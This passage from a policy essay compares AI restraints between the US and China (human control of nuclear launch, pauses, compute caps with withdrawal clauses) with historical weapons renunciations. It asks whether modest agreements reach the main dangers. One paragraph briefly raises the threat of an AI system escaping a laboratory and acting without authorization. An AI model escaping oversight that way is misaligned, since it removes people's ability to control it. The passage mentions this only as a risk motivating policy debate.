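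Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". He also wanted American laboratories to keep their lead, and the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips that week. On the day of the summit, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported a much wider disagreement about limits on the technology itself.

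### Giving up a use or halting training

A state that promises to limit how it uses AI keeps its models and the skills to build them, whereas a state that halts frontier training develops no new frontier models. The table gives rough judgments of how much a leading state would give up under each restraint, and which earlier decisions involved a similar loss.

| Restraint | What the state gives up | Likely marginal value | Closest earlier case |
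|---|---|---|---|
| A human decides on any nuclear use | Automatic launch | Low | Blinding lasers |
| A human takes part in major military operations | Full autonomy in large attacks | Low to medium, depending on what "major" means | Ford's limits on tear gas, which had broad exceptions |
| The leader pauses for a few months | Part of its lead | Medium | The neutron bomb, which Carter delayed |
| A cap on the computing power used to train a model | The largest training runs | Medium to high | The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s |
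| A lasting halt in frontier training | Every new frontier model | High, and rising with time | Submarines and bombers, which states kept |

Only the narrow promises about military use closely resemble the successful renunciations. Stokes and Remler think that talks about military AI could prevent accidents without unrealistic limits on new technology. As an example of existing restraint, they cite American principles for military AI, part of an international framework that began in 2023 and that 54 other countries now support. These principles guide conduct without requiring anyone to give up a type of weapon, which probably helps explain their popularity.

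Promises about use are also easy to break. A government that gives up autonomous attacks can keep the same model for planning, then change the model's instructions during a war to allow such attacks. A state gives up less when it can reverse a promise quickly, but its rivals have less reason to believe the promise.

Finke expects AI to keep improving under proposed international limits on the computing power used to train any one model, because data and algorithms would still get better. Signatories would still give up some of AI's benefits, so most proposals provide for the limit to end. Finke recommends letting a country withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, partly because a company has already built a frontier data center in about that time. A longer notice period could let a country outside the agreement catch up while the signatories were still bound.

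This concern with a quick exit shows how much a cap differs from the 1969 renunciation of biological weapons. The United States accepted a delay of years in restarting a program that its military leaders did not much want. A state that gave up large training runs might worry about a delay of months. If it acted alone, it could resume whenever it liked, but its rivals could train larger models in the meantime.

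Slowing down might also make a state less secure for reasons unrelated to the lost technology. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger could come from a long period before AGI when governments are unsure what their rivals can do. A faster and more open race might shorten that period. But her argument depends on openness, and countries are often secretive when they compete over a technology with military uses. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, warns that a government might attack a rival's AI program merely because it believes the rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. A visible slowdown could reduce that fear.

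### Can cheap restraints reach the main danger?

Many people who want to slow frontier AI worry that developers will lose control of very capable systems, or that such systems will help small groups kill large numbers of people. Keeping nuclear launches under human control would remove one terrible possibility but do little about either danger. An AI system that escapes from a laboratory can act without military authorization, and a terrorist group can misuse a model that no government uses in war. States may find the existing restraints easy to accept because they barely affect the development of more capable systems.

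McGuire considers the 2024 statement sensible, but does not think it can serve as a template for agreements limiting China's AI development, which Beijing is much less likely to accept. Some American officials do not want it to lead to such agreements. According to Stan, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that talks with China must not "drift toward global governance".

Supporters of small steps reply that such steps can prepare for larger ones. Stokes and Remler hope that discussions of accidents will gradually produce shared standards. The September summit brought no major breakthrough, but analysts valued the working groups it created, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Fujimoto and Benz think the world may not be ready for limits, so they suggest starting, as the superpowers did in the Cold War, with measures that help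 each side understand the other's military AI.

The history of weapons renunciations modestly supports this reply. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons made it harder for him to keep toxins, so a promise that gave up little led to one that gave up slightly more. But the United States then waited more than 20 years before promising to give up chemical weapons, which its military leaders valued more.

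The early agreements between the superpowers are similarly ambiguous. In 1963 the superpowers set up a hotline and banned nuclear tests except underground, and in 1972 they agreed to limit missiles. McGuire attributes the 1963 agreements to the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened both governments months before. If he is right, an incident channel may be useful mainly because it is already in place when a crisis changes what leaders want.

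Small steps are most likely to help if they make larger ones easier, for example by funding narrower substitutes or giving governments better evidence about whether they can control their systems. Repeating a promise does neither. Two years after the 2024 statement, Washington and Beijing have widened it to conventional war without explaining what it requires. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December 2026, and neither would have to give up much to agree at that meeting on what counts as a "major" military action.
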